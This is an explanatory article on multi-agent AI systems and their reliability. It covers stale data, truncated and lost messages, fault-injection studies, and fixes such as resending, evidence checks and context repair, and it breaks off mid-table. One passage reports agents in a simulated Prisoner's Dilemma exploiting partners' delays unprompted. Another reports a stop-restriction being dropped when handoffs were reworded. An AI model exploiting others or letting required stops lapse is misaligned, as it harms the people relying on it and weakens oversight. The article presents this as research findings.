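# How AI agents handle stale data, partial failures and contradictory instructions from other agents

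## What it means for one AI agent to depend on another

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal. The tools might be a database query, a web browser or a program that places orders. Software gives the model a task, then runs a loop in which it carries out the action the model proposes and returns the result, until the task ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent, so a single prompt and reply does not count.

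A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can change what the others do or know. They can do this by sending a message, calling another agent's interface, or writing a file that another agent reads. The agents can have the same design, as when ten copies of a coding agent each work on their own part of a program. When one agent relies on a result or instruction from another, the agent that supplies it is upstream and the agent that relies on it is downstream.

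An orchestrator is an agent, or an ordinary program, that divides a task among other agents and collects their results. In a handoff, one agent passes a result, an instruction or a task to another. An agent's context is the text its model sees when producing its next output, including earlier messages and tool results. Other agents cannot see a fact in that context until it is shared with them. Shared state means files, databases or memory that several agents read and change. A system's topology is the pattern of who sends messages to whom. In a star, every agent exchanges messages with one supervisor, and in an assembly line, each agent passes its work to the next. Two standards govern much of this traffic. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, connects agents to each other.

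As a running example, suppose a shop uses three agents, under an orchestrator, to restock one product. The stock agent reports 400 units on hand, and the forecast agent predicts sales of 1,000. The purchasing agent subtracts the stock from the forecast and orders 600 units. It sees only the two messages, not the shelves or past sales, so it can subtract correctly and still order the wrong amount.

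Systems built like this on purpose were still uncommon in mid-2026. Staff at the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted used many agents but seldom connected them. The main exception was coding tools that send out worker agents in parallel. Some customer-service systems had a router agent that passed a query to a specialist, usually with all of the original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. But agents that nobody meant to connect can also come to depend on each other, because they work on the same documents, calendars or code.

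### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineering, the study of how far one can justifiably rely on a system, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A fault is the underlying defect or disturbance. An error is the wrong state that the fault produces inside the system. A failure occurs when the service the system delivers departs from the intended one. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes the three as a chain that can continue from one system into the next, since the failure of one component is a fault for whatever relies on it.

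Suppose the shop has 250 units in its north warehouse and 150 in its south warehouse, and the stock agent's message breaks off after the first line, which gives the northern stock. The break is the fault, and the error is the figure of 250 that the purchasing agent now has in its context as the total stock. If nothing corrects the error, the purchasing agent orders 750 units, 150 too many, which is the failure. That order is then a fault for any agent that books storage space based on it. This is also a partial failure, in which some parts of a system or some steps of a task have failed and others have not. Half of one message is missing, but the forecast is fine and the purchasing agent works as designed.

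The distinction is useful because a fault may have no effect, and an error may be caught before it reaches the outside world. There are therefore two places to intervene before anyone orders too much.

Failures also differ in whether anyone can see them. An explicit failure produces a signal such as an error message, a timeout or a crash. A silent failure is a wrong outcome reached without any error, warning or stop. Estimates of the share of failures that are silent range from about a fifth in *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) to three quarters in the experiments of *MAESTRO* (2026), under different definitions and test conditions.

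### Four ways to respond to bad input

When an agent's input is missing, incomplete, out of date or wrong, its work can end in one of four ways. With the broken stock report they look like this:

1. A correct result. The purchasing agent queries the warehouse database itself, finds 400 units and orders 600.
2. A reduced result, declared as reduced. The agent drafts an order for at most 750 units, and the draft states that the stock count covers only one warehouse.
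3. A harmless stop. No order goes out, and the orchestrator receives a message with the reason.
4. A wrong result presented as sound. The agent orders 750 units without comment.

Safe degradation means the second or third outcome. The first needs no degradation, and the fourth is the silent failure. Stopping is harmless only if it leaves nothing half-done and the delay matters little, which may not be true for a shop about to run out of stock.

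The fourth outcome is troublesome because it looks so much like the first. Both end in a clean order, and a manager who sees only the order cannot tell whether 600 or 750 is the right number. The broken message doesn't show that anything is missing, so the agent can reach any of the first three outcomes only by luck unless something else shows that the report is incomplete. That could be a line in its instructions saying that the shop has two warehouses, or a total at the foot of the stock report.

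### Why free text changes the problem

Distributed software, in which programs on separate machines cooperate by exchanging messages, has always had to cope with messages that are lost, late, duplicated or damaged. Engineers detect damage with a checksum, a short number computed from a message's contents, and handle loss with timers and retransmission. A structured format also lets the receiving program reject a record that lacks a required field. If the stock figure were sent as a record with a required field for each warehouse, a record without the southern field would fail the check and the purchasing program would never run.

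Agents often exchange open-ended text, and each interprets what it receives. A language model can read "North warehouse: 250 units" and compute with it, and it will usually produce fluent output even when its input lacks a fact. Zhou and colleagues centre their account of communication faults on messages that stay readable while their content is incomplete, stale, corrupted or attached to the wrong task, so the workflow carries on. In their example, delivery strips out part of the evidence that a verifier agent needs, but the remaining message is well formed and the verifier accepts it.

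Zhou and colleagues trace each fault through four stages: the source of the disturbance, the symptom that the receiving agent can observe, the consequence for the rest of the workflow, and the outcome of the task. The stages do not match up one to one. A network disturbance may cause no symptom, and several different disturbances may cause the same one. Some faults arise outside the network, when the software that runs the agents delivers messages in the wrong order or repeats an old one. The paper draws on the end-to-end principle, an old rule of network design. Where correctness depends on what a message means for the task, the check belongs at the ends, with the software that knows what the message is for. For example, a checksum on a truncated stock report might pass if the report was already cut short before it entered the network.

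Ordinary programs also act on wrong data, since a well-formed record that gives the stock as 40 instead of 400 passes a format check. Nor do agents use only free text. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues describe a developer's report from the framework CrewAI in which a manager agent passed a structured object to a tool that expected plain text. The tool's format check rejected the object, and the developer had an error message to work from. In a report from another framework, PraisonAI, the web domain that the user had specified was not passed from the agents' memory to their tools. The tools used a built-in default, example.com, and the agents continued with it. Free text makes damage easier to overlook, and so does any mechanism that replaces a missing value with a plausible one.

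### How often coordination goes wrong

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, compiled the best-known catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They collected 1,642 traces, or logs of complete runs, from seven open-source systems that worked on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. Six experts first read about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and drew up categories of failure. Three annotators then revised the definitions until their labels largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (the measure corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model, OpenAI's o1, labelled the full collection, with a kappa of 0.77 against the human experts.

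The result was 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Adding up the shares of the individual kinds gives about 44% for system design, 32% for misalignment between agents and 24% for checking results. The most common kind was needlessly repeating completed steps (15.7%), followed by taking actions that did not match the agent's own reasoning (13.2%).

The most obvious breakdowns in dependence are rare. Failures to pass on information another agent needed make up 0.85%, and cases of an agent disregarding another's input make up 1.9%. Cases in which an agent went ahead on a wrong assumption when it should have asked are more frequent, at 6.8%. Withholding information and failing to ask for it can occur together. In one trace, the agent in charge of a phone app knew the required username format but did not tell the supervisor agent. The supervisor did not ask, and repeated login failures ended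 the task. Cemri and colleagues warn that these labels are hard to assign, because missing information looks much the same whether one agent left it out, another ignored it, or the software dropped it from the context. They also note that these breakdowns occurred between agents of the same framework, writing to each other in ordinary language. A common message format, such as MCP or A2A provides, would not have prevented them.

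Cemri and colleagues argue that failures in multi-agent systems come from the way people arrange the models rather than from the models themselves. They tested this on ChatDev, a system of agents that play the roles of a software company. Keeping the same model but giving the agent in the role of chief executive the last word raised task success by 9.4%. Adding a check of the finished program against the overall aim of the task raised it by 15.6%. ChatDev's existing reviews had been shallow enough to pass a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess. These gains support the claim that design matters, but they don't test the further conjecture that better models will not remove the failures. Most of the runs used models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation, which later models have long overtaken, so the paper's failure rates, from 41% to 86.7% depending on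 system and benchmark, are out of date.

Some of the failures in the MAST catalogue also depend on how the systems were built. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), MAST is based on systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, and three of its kinds of failure (repeated steps, lost conversation history and conversations that restart) do not arise when each agent holds its own context. Those three include the most common kind and make up about a fifth of the failures MAST counted.

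For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) gathered 22,848 closed issues from 21 open-source projects on GitHub. Issues are public reports in which users of a project describe bugs or ask for changes. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent behaviour, and a manual review cut these to 944, which the researchers sorted into 17 categories.

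| Category | Share of the 944 issues | A typical report |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and execution | 22.0% | A sub-agent could not hand control back to the main agent |
| Memory and state management | 14.7% | The second agent often could not see what the first had stored |
| Feature requests | 13.2% | A user wanted a different model for each agent |
| Implementation | 10.6% | A copied agent crashed on a mismatched reference |
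| Tools | 9.2% | An agent called a function that did not exist |
| Integration | 6.7% | A live service did not work with sub-agents |
| Communication | 2.6% | An agent sometimes sent malformed messages to the others |
| Ten other categories | 21.0% | Wrong role labels, missing documentation, slow responses |

The most common problems in the largest category were failed handoffs and other lapses of coordination, with 62 reports. In the second largest, the most common was loss of context between agents, with 42. The figure for communication is low compared with the 32% that MAST assigns to misalignment between agents, but the two labels cover different things. Rehman and colleagues use "communication" mostly for malformed messages and broken connections. A message that arrives intact but lacks a fact the next agent needs would usually fall under orchestration or memory. They could identify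 causes in 57.2% of the issues. Among these, the largest group (29.4%) was workflow problems, including handoffs that lost data and steps that acted on outdated intermediate results.

These percentages are shares of 944 issue reports, 268 of which came from two projects, Adk-python and Agno. They do not measure how often runs fail, because nobody files an issue about a run that went well. A later catalogue, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), has a related limit, since it draws only on multi-round runs that ended in a wrong answer. Issue trackers also probably underrepresent silent failures, because someone has to notice a problem before reporting it. Users notice a crash at once, but an order for 750 units instead of 600 may look like the result of a busy month.

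## Missing, late and incomplete messages

Researchers who deliberately damage messages can also count failures that no user would report, because they know what each message originally contained. Zhou and colleagues did this in more than 29,000 runs of multi-agent systems, in what they describe as the first empirical study devoted to communication faults between agents.

### What the receiving agent gets

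If the stock report never arrives, the purchasing agent may wait for it, or the software may start the agent anyway with only the sales forecast in its context. For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) gathered public discussions of problems with MCP tool servers and classified 14,829 of them as failures. In 1,217 of these a call never got a response, and in 10,393 the server returned an explicit error. The discussions come from GitHub, where people mostly report faults they can reproduce, so the counts don't measure how often calls fail in use.

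While the receiver is still waiting, it cannot tell a late message from a lost one, so software sets a deadline and treats the message as missing after that. When Zhou and colleagues slowed the network by a fixed delay, the agents received a late message in 58.3% of runs and hit a timeout in 41.7%. A late report may also be stale, for example if it lists stock that the shop has since sold.

Delayed messages can change how agents behave even when the content is correct. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), two agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner but both do badly if they exploit each other. With several models, the agents took advantage of their partner's slow responses as the delay grew, without being told to. The game was simulated, and neither agent relied on the other for facts.

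A duplicate message is harmless if it only repeats a fact. The purchasing agent can read the same stock figure twice and still order 600 units. If the repeated message is an instruction to order, the shop may end up with 1,200. In the network tests by Zhou and colleagues, duplicated packets (the small pieces a network splits traffic into) did not reach the agents as duplicate messages, but the agents received a duplicate every time the software resent a message after an apparent failure.

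Messages can also arrive out of order. If a correction to the forecast arrives before the forecast itself, the purchasing agent may treat the older figure as the latest. Rehman and colleagues collected a report from one developer who found that events from agents running in parallel could interleave. A related fault is the stale replay, in which an old message arrives again as if it were new.

Finally, a message may arrive once, on time and in readable form, with part of its content missing.

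In 36.0% of the 3,600 runs in which Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network, the receiving agent showed none of the symptoms they tracked. A timeout could come from lost data, an uneven delay, a reset connection or several other disturbances. An agent that sees only the timeout therefore doesn't know whether the sender received the request or acted on it.

### An order for 700 units

Suppose the shop keeps its 400 units in four warehouses, with 100 in each, and the stock report lists only three of the warehouses. The purchasing agent subtracts 300 units from the forecast of 1,000 and orders 700, when 600 would have been enough. The shop pays for 100 units too many, and its log contains only successful steps, because the message arrived on time and was readable, the arithmetic was right, and the supplier had no reason to refuse the order.

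A known number of warehouses, a total at the end of the report, or a mark where the text was cut off can reveal that content is missing. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 56,164 tool results in the logs of coding agents, 518 of which carried a mark showing that the software had cut them short. The agent's next step was a narrower query in 76.9% of the 468 cases where the mark came with advice, such as to narrow the search, and in 44.0% of the 50 cases where it didn't. The advice wasn't randomly assigned, so part of this difference may come from other ways the coding tools vary, and the logs don't show whether the agents found the missing content.

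A message can also lose content without a network fault, when an agent rewrites it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested handoffs that contained a restriction, such as a missing approval that should stop the work. The restriction survived in all 120 trials when the next agent received it directly as recorded state. Two kinds of rewording cut the survival rate to 65.8%. One put a deadline ahead of the restriction, so that a stop looked like a change to work already under way. The other left the missing approval for a later agent to settle. The reworded handoffs still read well, so the next agent had little reason to suspect a problem.

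### How Zhou and colleagues damaged messages

Zhou and colleagues took 100 tasks from five areas: a simulated online shop, the administration pages of such a shop, a simulated discussion forum, bug fixes in real software projects (from the benchmark SWE-bench) and office work in a simulated company. They built three topologies in AutoGen, an open-source framework for multi-agent systems.

- Sequential: a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that makes the final decision.
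- Hierarchical: a supervisor gives the worker its task, then checks the evidence and decides by itself.
- Flat: the sequential chain stays, and the worker's evidence also goes straight to the deciding agent on a second path.

Software between sender and receiver could drop, delay, repeat or alter a message at one of three stages: the request that tells the worker what to do, the observation that brings back what a tool or website returned, or the evidence handoff that carries the worker's results to the agent that checks them or makes the decision.

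The main experiment used six faults. Five affected the evidence handoff: non-delivery, a missed deadline, missing parts, altered content and the replay of an old message. The sixth was a request that never arrived. The researchers ran every combination of task, topology, model and fault three times, along with clean runs in which the same software passed messages on unchanged. Of 16,200 planned faults, 15,882 took effect. In the other runs, the work ended before the target message was due.

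The system's later behaviour changed after 89.4% of the faults, and 80.2% of the damaged runs failed. Another 1,457 runs succeeded even though the fault had visibly affected them. Each of these runs contained a fault by design, so the figures measure the harm that one damaged message does, not how often messages go wrong. The runs used a single framework and three modest models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B), and Zhou and colleagues restrict their conclusions to these settings.

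### Why incomplete messages fail silently

Zhou and colleagues counted a failure as silent if the run carried on after the fault, with no immediate rejection or stop, and then failed. They had complete detection records for 8,335 failures, roughly two thirds of the total, and 1,722 of these (20.7%) were silent. The rate depends heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Stage | Share of failures that were silent |
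|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | Evidence handoff | 76.2% |
| Altered content | Evidence handoff | 26.3% |
| Stale replay | Evidence handoff | 10.0% |
| Non-delivery | Request | 2.3% |
| Non-delivery | Evidence handoff | 0% |
| Missed deadline | Evidence handoff | 0% |

Messages with missing parts account for 69.6% of all silent failures. The overall rate of 20.7% is therefore a poor guide to the rate in any particular system. The experiment scheduled each of the six faults equally often, but a system that mostly truncates messages would have a far higher rate than one that mostly loses them.

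Timers explain much of the pattern, because they catch a message that never arrives but let an incomplete one through. If the shop loses the whole stock report, the purchasing agent has nothing to subtract and the order probably stalls, but if it loses only a quarter of the report, the order goes out based on the incomplete figures.

Single agents also notice explicit tool errors more often than wrong results that look valid. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 1,920 trials with six models, comparing explicit errors with results that were wrong but well formed, such as a list missing one item or a number shifted by 20 to 60%. Agents treated the explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and the wrong results in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded, so part of the 58.8% may be general wariness. For one pair of Claude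 models, Kraishan added an instruction to check briefly after every call whether the result was what the agent expected. The agents detected 60.6% of the wrong results without this instruction and 59.6% with it, though Kraishan tested only one wording on one model family.

*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap. It gave five agent configurations ten tests for each kind of fault. On average, they passed 8.6 to 10 tests for each kind of fault in running a tool, and 4.2 to 5.2 for each kind of fault in data quality.

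The 76.2% silent-failure rate for missing parts partly reflects lost evidence, not only wrong answers, because of how Zhou and colleagues define success. In tasks that rest on evidence, a run may have to show that the expected evidence reached the end of the workflow, as well as give the right answer. In one forum run, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required fields, and the run counted as a failure even though the final answer was correct. There is a case for this rule, since an answer without its evidence may be right by luck and nobody downstream can check it, but a user who only wanted the answer would have been satisfied.

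### When a second path helps

The 80.2% failure rate combines topologies that performed very differently under faults. The flat topology had a success rate of 53.0%, compared with 3.3% for the sequential one and 3.2% for the hierarchical one.

Agents fail some tasks even without a fault, so Zhou and colleagues also computed a clean-conditional loss, which is the failure rate among damaged runs whose matching clean run succeeded. If agents solve 80 of 100 tasks in clean runs, but only 20 of those 80 when a message goes missing, the loss is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The loss was between 96.5% and 97.2% for the sequential and hierarchical topologies, depending on the model, and between 36.8% and 61.6% for the flat one.

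Nearly all of the flat topology's advantage over the sequential topology came from cases where the fault affected the evidence handoff. When that message never arrived, the flat topology's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher, and when the message's content was altered, it was 42.3 points higher. When the fault affected a request or an observation, the difference stayed below 0.7 points.

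The worker's results travel to the deciding agent by two routes, so if the evidence handoff is lost, the direct route still delivers them. If the request to the worker is lost, the worker produces no evidence to send by either route. In one task, agents had to identify two book titles. No agent looked the titles up when the request was lost, but they still reached the deciding agent by the direct route when the evidence handoff was lost.

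A second path is not the only way to get information back. The administration tasks let the worker consult pages repeatedly, and the success rates for DeepSeek V4 Flash show what that is worth. The table covers only tasks that succeeded in clean runs, and each column gives the success rate when one kind of message never arrived:

| Topology | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence handoff lost |
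|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

A worker that lost an observation could often look again. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 such runs in the sequential and hierarchical topologies. In 82 of them, a later message brought the table the worker needed, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without such a message failed. The evidence handoff comes after the worker has finished browsing, and none of the 110 matching runs contained another tool call after that point. Workers could not recover this way in forum tasks, bug fixes or office work, where every matched run that lost a request or an observation failed, whatever the topology.

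The experiment favoured the flat topology in one respect, because the direct path carried a copy of the evidence from before the point where the fault struck, so the two routes could not fail together. In a real system they might share a network connection or a summarising step, or the worker might leave out the fourth warehouse before either copy went out. The 66.5 points therefore measure the benefit of having a route that the fault does not affect.

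The second path also did little to reduce silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones among the runs that Zhou and colleagues could match. The flat topology mostly removed failures that would have raised an alarm, so silent failures made up 51.6% of its remaining failures, compared with 18.6% of failures in the sequential topology. Someone who adds a second path should expect far fewer failures in total but almost as many silent ones.

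Whether altered evidence or missing parts do more harm depends on the task. In the flat topology, altered evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of bug fixes. Missing parts caused 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of bug fixes to fail. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how each task uses evidence. The bug-fixing workflow requires explicit evidence for the final decision, and an incomplete message no longer contains it. In the shopping tasks, the action on the site may already have succeeded before the message about it goes wrong. The bug fixes failed even though the second path carried an intact copy, probably because the incomplete message gave the deciding agent a second version that looked usable. When a message is absent, the agent has only the intact version to use.

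### Changing the model or changing the topology

Zhou and colleagues then took 1,408 damaged cases that they had run with all three models and all three topologies, and checked which changes would have recovered the failures. Swapping the model recovered between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat topology recovered between 19.3% and 27.0%. The two changes recovered almost entirely different cases.

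A model cannot recover missing information from the message alone. If the stock figure for the fourth warehouse is gone, a more capable purchasing agent can at best suspect that it is missing, which helps only if the workflow lets the agent ask again. The sequential and hierarchical workflows mostly did not allow this once the evidence handoff had failed. In the flat topology, the choice of model did matter because the model still had some information to work with, and clean-conditional loss ranged from 36.8% to 61.6% across models.

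The comparison covered three modest models and changed the provider and serving set-up along with the model, so it can't settle how the strongest models would do. Other studies give no sign that capability alone closes the gap. Iannillo and colleagues tested two sizes of one open model, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, under tool faults. The larger one kept no greater share of its fault-free score, although the uncertainty was wide enough to allow a modest benefit, and the test left out truncated results. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. *MAS-FIRE* (2026), another fault-injection study, reports that designs with a feedback loop neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse, and that stronger models were not uniformly more robust.

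### Resending, checking and fetching again

In a further 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection. Delivery protection resends messages that seem to have been lost and discards repeats of requests it has already handled, so that resending does not cause an action to happen twice. Content protection checks whether the evidence contains what the task requires and, if not, fetches the information again.

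Of 106 failures without protection, resending and duplicate suppression recovered 67.9%, and the evidence check recovered the remaining 32.1%, with no overlap. When messages were not delivered or were delivered more than once, resending and duplicate suppression raised success from 0% to 100%. The evidence check raised it from 55.6% to 100% when parts of the evidence were missing, and from 50.0% to 100% when identity details in the evidence were corrupted. Every run with stale replay in this group of tasks succeeded without protection, so the experiment could not show whether either mechanism helps against it. Old messages can still cause harm, since the main experiment recorded failures after stale replays, and a tenth of those failures were silent.

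In the shop example, resending would recover a stock report that never arrived, but it would not fix one that covers only three of the four warehouses, because the software would not detect an error. The evidence check would count the warehouses, find one missing and query the warehouse database. It would query the database rather than request the report again because another copy would lack the same warehouse.

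Zhou and colleagues tested this limit by letting the same corruption reach more and more of the routes by which the evidence could travel. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of 18, without protection and then with both mechanisms together:

| Reach of the corruption | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence handoff only | 0, then 18 | 18, then 18 |
| First handoff and every recovery message | 0, then 0 | 18, then 18 |
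| Every path that carries evidence | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

In all of these runs the action on the website succeeded, but the workflow ended without reliable evidence. When no route delivers such evidence, neither a check nor a second path can produce it, and safe degradation is the best possible outcome.

The evidence check was useful even when every run succeeded. In a smaller test, all the damaged runs in the flat topology succeeded without protection, but in 97.2% of them some agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The check removed those acceptances without changing the success rate. A team that looked only at finished tasks would miss this benefit, though the incorrect evidence could still mislead anyone who later used it for another purpose.

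Fetching information again adds traffic, but a system can limit this to cases where a check fails. A system that re-read its evidence only after a failed check made two fewer web requests in each clean run than one that re-read it every time. This cut requests by 15.4% in the sequential topology and 13.3% in the flat one, with no change in success.

The harder part is that somebody must write down what complete evidence looks like. This is easy for a stock report, where a list of four warehouses is enough. It is much harder when agents are investigating something and pass each other notes on what they have found. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured what such notes lose along a chain of agents and found a loss with every model tested. It proposes that this happens because notes carry conclusions. If a pattern becomes clear only when observations from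 several agents are combined, no single agent knows that its own observation matters, so it leaves the observation out and the next agent never sees it. A check for required fields would not catch this, because nobody could have known to require that field. Most of the loss arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous note. Keeping the original observations where later agents can read them would at least let those agents check them.

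## Data that has gone out of date

A message can arrive complete and on time and still mislead the agent that receives it, because the facts have changed since. Suppose the stock agent counts 400 units at nine o'clock and reports them correctly. At ten the shop sells 250 of them to a wholesale customer, whom the sales forecast does not cover. At eleven the purchasing agent subtracts 400 from 1,000 and orders 600 units. Only 150 units are left, so the right order is 850. (The wholesale customer matters to the sum. If the forecast had already counted those 250 sales, only 750 would still lie ahead, and 600 would be right.)

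The figure of 400 stays in the purchasing agent's context because a tool result is a snapshot. The software that runs an agent keeps a record of the run and builds the context from it before each call to the model. It copies in the old stock report every time, so the report looks the same at eleven as it did at nine. The context contains no other sign that the figure has changed.

### What counts as stale

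Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give a formal definition. Suppose an agent reads a source R, such as a file or a database table, and call the result o. At a later step j of the run, o is stale if both of these conditions hold:

1. o is still in the agent's context at step j.
2. o ≠ read(R, j), where read(R, j) is the content that reading R at step j would return.

Stale data causes a failure only if the agent treats o as current and produces an output that conflicts with read(R, j). In the shop example, the figure of 400 went stale at ten o'clock, and the failure happened an hour later, when the order was placed.

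Data is stale when it no longer matches what it describes, regardless of its age. A product's dimensions can stay correct for years, while a stock count may be wrong within a minute. Some researchers use the word differently. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), a study of deleting old tool results to save space, calls an observation stale once it is a set number of turns old, even if its content is still correct.

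Under the definition, any difference makes an observation stale, even the sale of a single unit, which would hardly affect the order. But the definition leaves out facts that expire simply because time passes. A supplier's quote valid until Friday reads the same on Saturday, so the observation still matches its source even though the price no longer applies. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) studies such cases, in which the date changes but no new information arrives.

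Stale data is harder to detect after a handoff. The purchasing agent never read the warehouse database, only the stock agent's message, and rereading that message would return the same 400. To find out whether the figure is still current, the purchasing agent has to check the database, which it can do only if the message names its source.

### When a file changes after an agent has read it

Liu and colleagues measured how often stale observations cause wrong answers, using 40 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several documents. They saved the documents for each question as files and replaced one or more of the relevant facts with plausible false ones, such as a different date. The test software restored the original text, usually as soon as an agent had read a false sentence and always before it could submit an answer. The files were then correct,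 but the agent's context could still contain the outdated sentence. A task counted as recovered if the agent's final answer was correct.

Each model worked through the tasks under four conditions:

- No help: the old results stayed in the context unchanged.
- Alert: the software added a line to the next tool result, stating that the file had changed.
- Diff tool: the agent could call a tool that showed the old and new wording side by side, and it could not submit an answer until it had seen the latest changes.
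- Automatic repair: a program called Concord found the outdated text in the context and corrected or removed it.

| Model | No help | Alert | Diff tool | Automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| GLM 5.2 | 37.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.0% | 77.5% | 95.0% | 100% |

All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when no file changed, so the failures come from the outdated text, not the difficulty of the questions. In some of the recoveries without help, the models may have relied on what they already knew rather than on the files, since HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia.

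The diff tool was the best of the methods that left the correction to the agent, but it used many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). GLM 5.2 called it at least twice in 21 of the 40 tasks. Across the three models combined, automatic repair used 46.4% fewer tokens than the diff tool.

### Why an alert is not enough

The alert names the file that changed but does not include the new content, so it helps only if the agent reads the file again. Liu and colleagues examined the 40 GLM 5.2 runs with alerts. The agent re-read a file after the alert in 18 runs, and 17 of those ended in the right answer. It did not re-read in the other 22, and 6 of those ended in the right answer. In 14 of the 22, the alert came only when the agent was already trying to submit. Because the agents chose whether to re-read, the 18 runs may have included the easier tasks, but the gap is so wide that this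 probably does not explain all of it.

An agent can have the new value in its context and still use an old one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, call the error of answering with an old value of the right variable "stale binding". They gave models texts that reassigned a variable several times and asked for its current value. In one set of these tests, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, failed 333 times, and in 331 of those failures it returned an old value. It was nearly perfect on texts of the same length in which the variable never changed.

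The model still held the new value internally. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to read the current value from the model's internal activations. In dialogues about changing preferences where Qwen answered with an old value, the probe gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%. They trace the error to attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier parts of the text when it produces the next word. Several old values can together receive more attention than the one current value. When they shifted attention towards the current value, most of these errors disappeared.

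Stronger models handle simple reassignments well. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly even with 256 old values in the text. But recent models still often fail on long histories of dependent changes. Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations each and asked models about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and another nine of its responses hit the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they received the final state directly.

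This is a reason for the shop to give the purchasing agent "150 units on hand" rather than "400 units" followed by a list of sales. Where a notice appears may matter too. *Experience Rot* (2026) tests whether agents check an environment that has changed since they learned to use it. It found that agents used documentation attached to the task message, but used it much less when it was in the standing instructions or tool descriptions.

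### How automatic repair works

Concord sits between the software that runs the agent and the sources that the agent reads. It works in three steps:

1. Registration. When a tool result enters the context, Concord records where it stands, which source it came from, which version of the source the agent saw and which part the agent read, for example lines 10 to 20 of a file. It keeps this link in both directions, because news of a change arrives from the source and the repair goes to the context.
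2. Invalidation. A component attached to the source reports a change. Concord looks up every recorded result that depends on the source, including results in other agents' contexts, and checks whether the change touches the part that the agent read. An edit to line 300 leaves a reading of lines 10 to 20 valid.
3. Reconciliation. Concord applies a rule that the developer has chosen for stale results. It can replace the text with the current content, add a warning, leave the text out of later contexts, or require the agent to read the source again.

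The version of Concord that Liu and colleagues tested identified each state of a file by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. If the old and new passages were similar enough, Concord corrected the text in place. Otherwise, it removed the old passage and prompted the agent to reread the file. Both methods removed the outdated text from the context before the model's next call, which neither the alert nor the diff tool does.

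In the shop, Concord could correct the stock agent's own query result from 400 to 150. But it doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions based on a stale observation, so it would not correct the stock agent's message, a note in the purchasing agent's plan to order 600 units, or the order itself. Liu and colleagues leave this harder problem to future work, though it is the one that matters most when agents rely on each other's reports.

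The perfect score also comes from a small benchmark that the researchers built to produce this fault. With no failures in 40 tasks, the true failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 7% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Every task contained a change, usually just after the agent had read the file. The prototype detected only edits made through one patching tool, so it would miss a file that another program changed directly. Liu and colleagues didn't compare it with an agent that re-reads every file before it answers, which might do as well on tasks this short. They warn that the result does not imply perfect reliability elsewhere.

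### Memories that outlast the facts

Many agents also keep notes between sessions, which leaves more time for the facts to change. A new fact may make an old note wrong without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that he cycles to work every day and, months later, that he has broken his leg. The assistant should then stop planning bicycle commutes.

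Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such conflicts and hid the two statements in long conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half the conflicts, both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities in a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as with the broken leg. For each conflict they asked three questions, 1,200 in all. One asked directly whether the old fact still held. Another took the old fact for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the user's daily bike rides. The third was an ordinary request, such as a commuting plan for the week, whose answer should reflect the change. The table gives the share of correct responses for five of the systems, averaged over both halves:

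| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the false assumption | Acts on the change | Overall |
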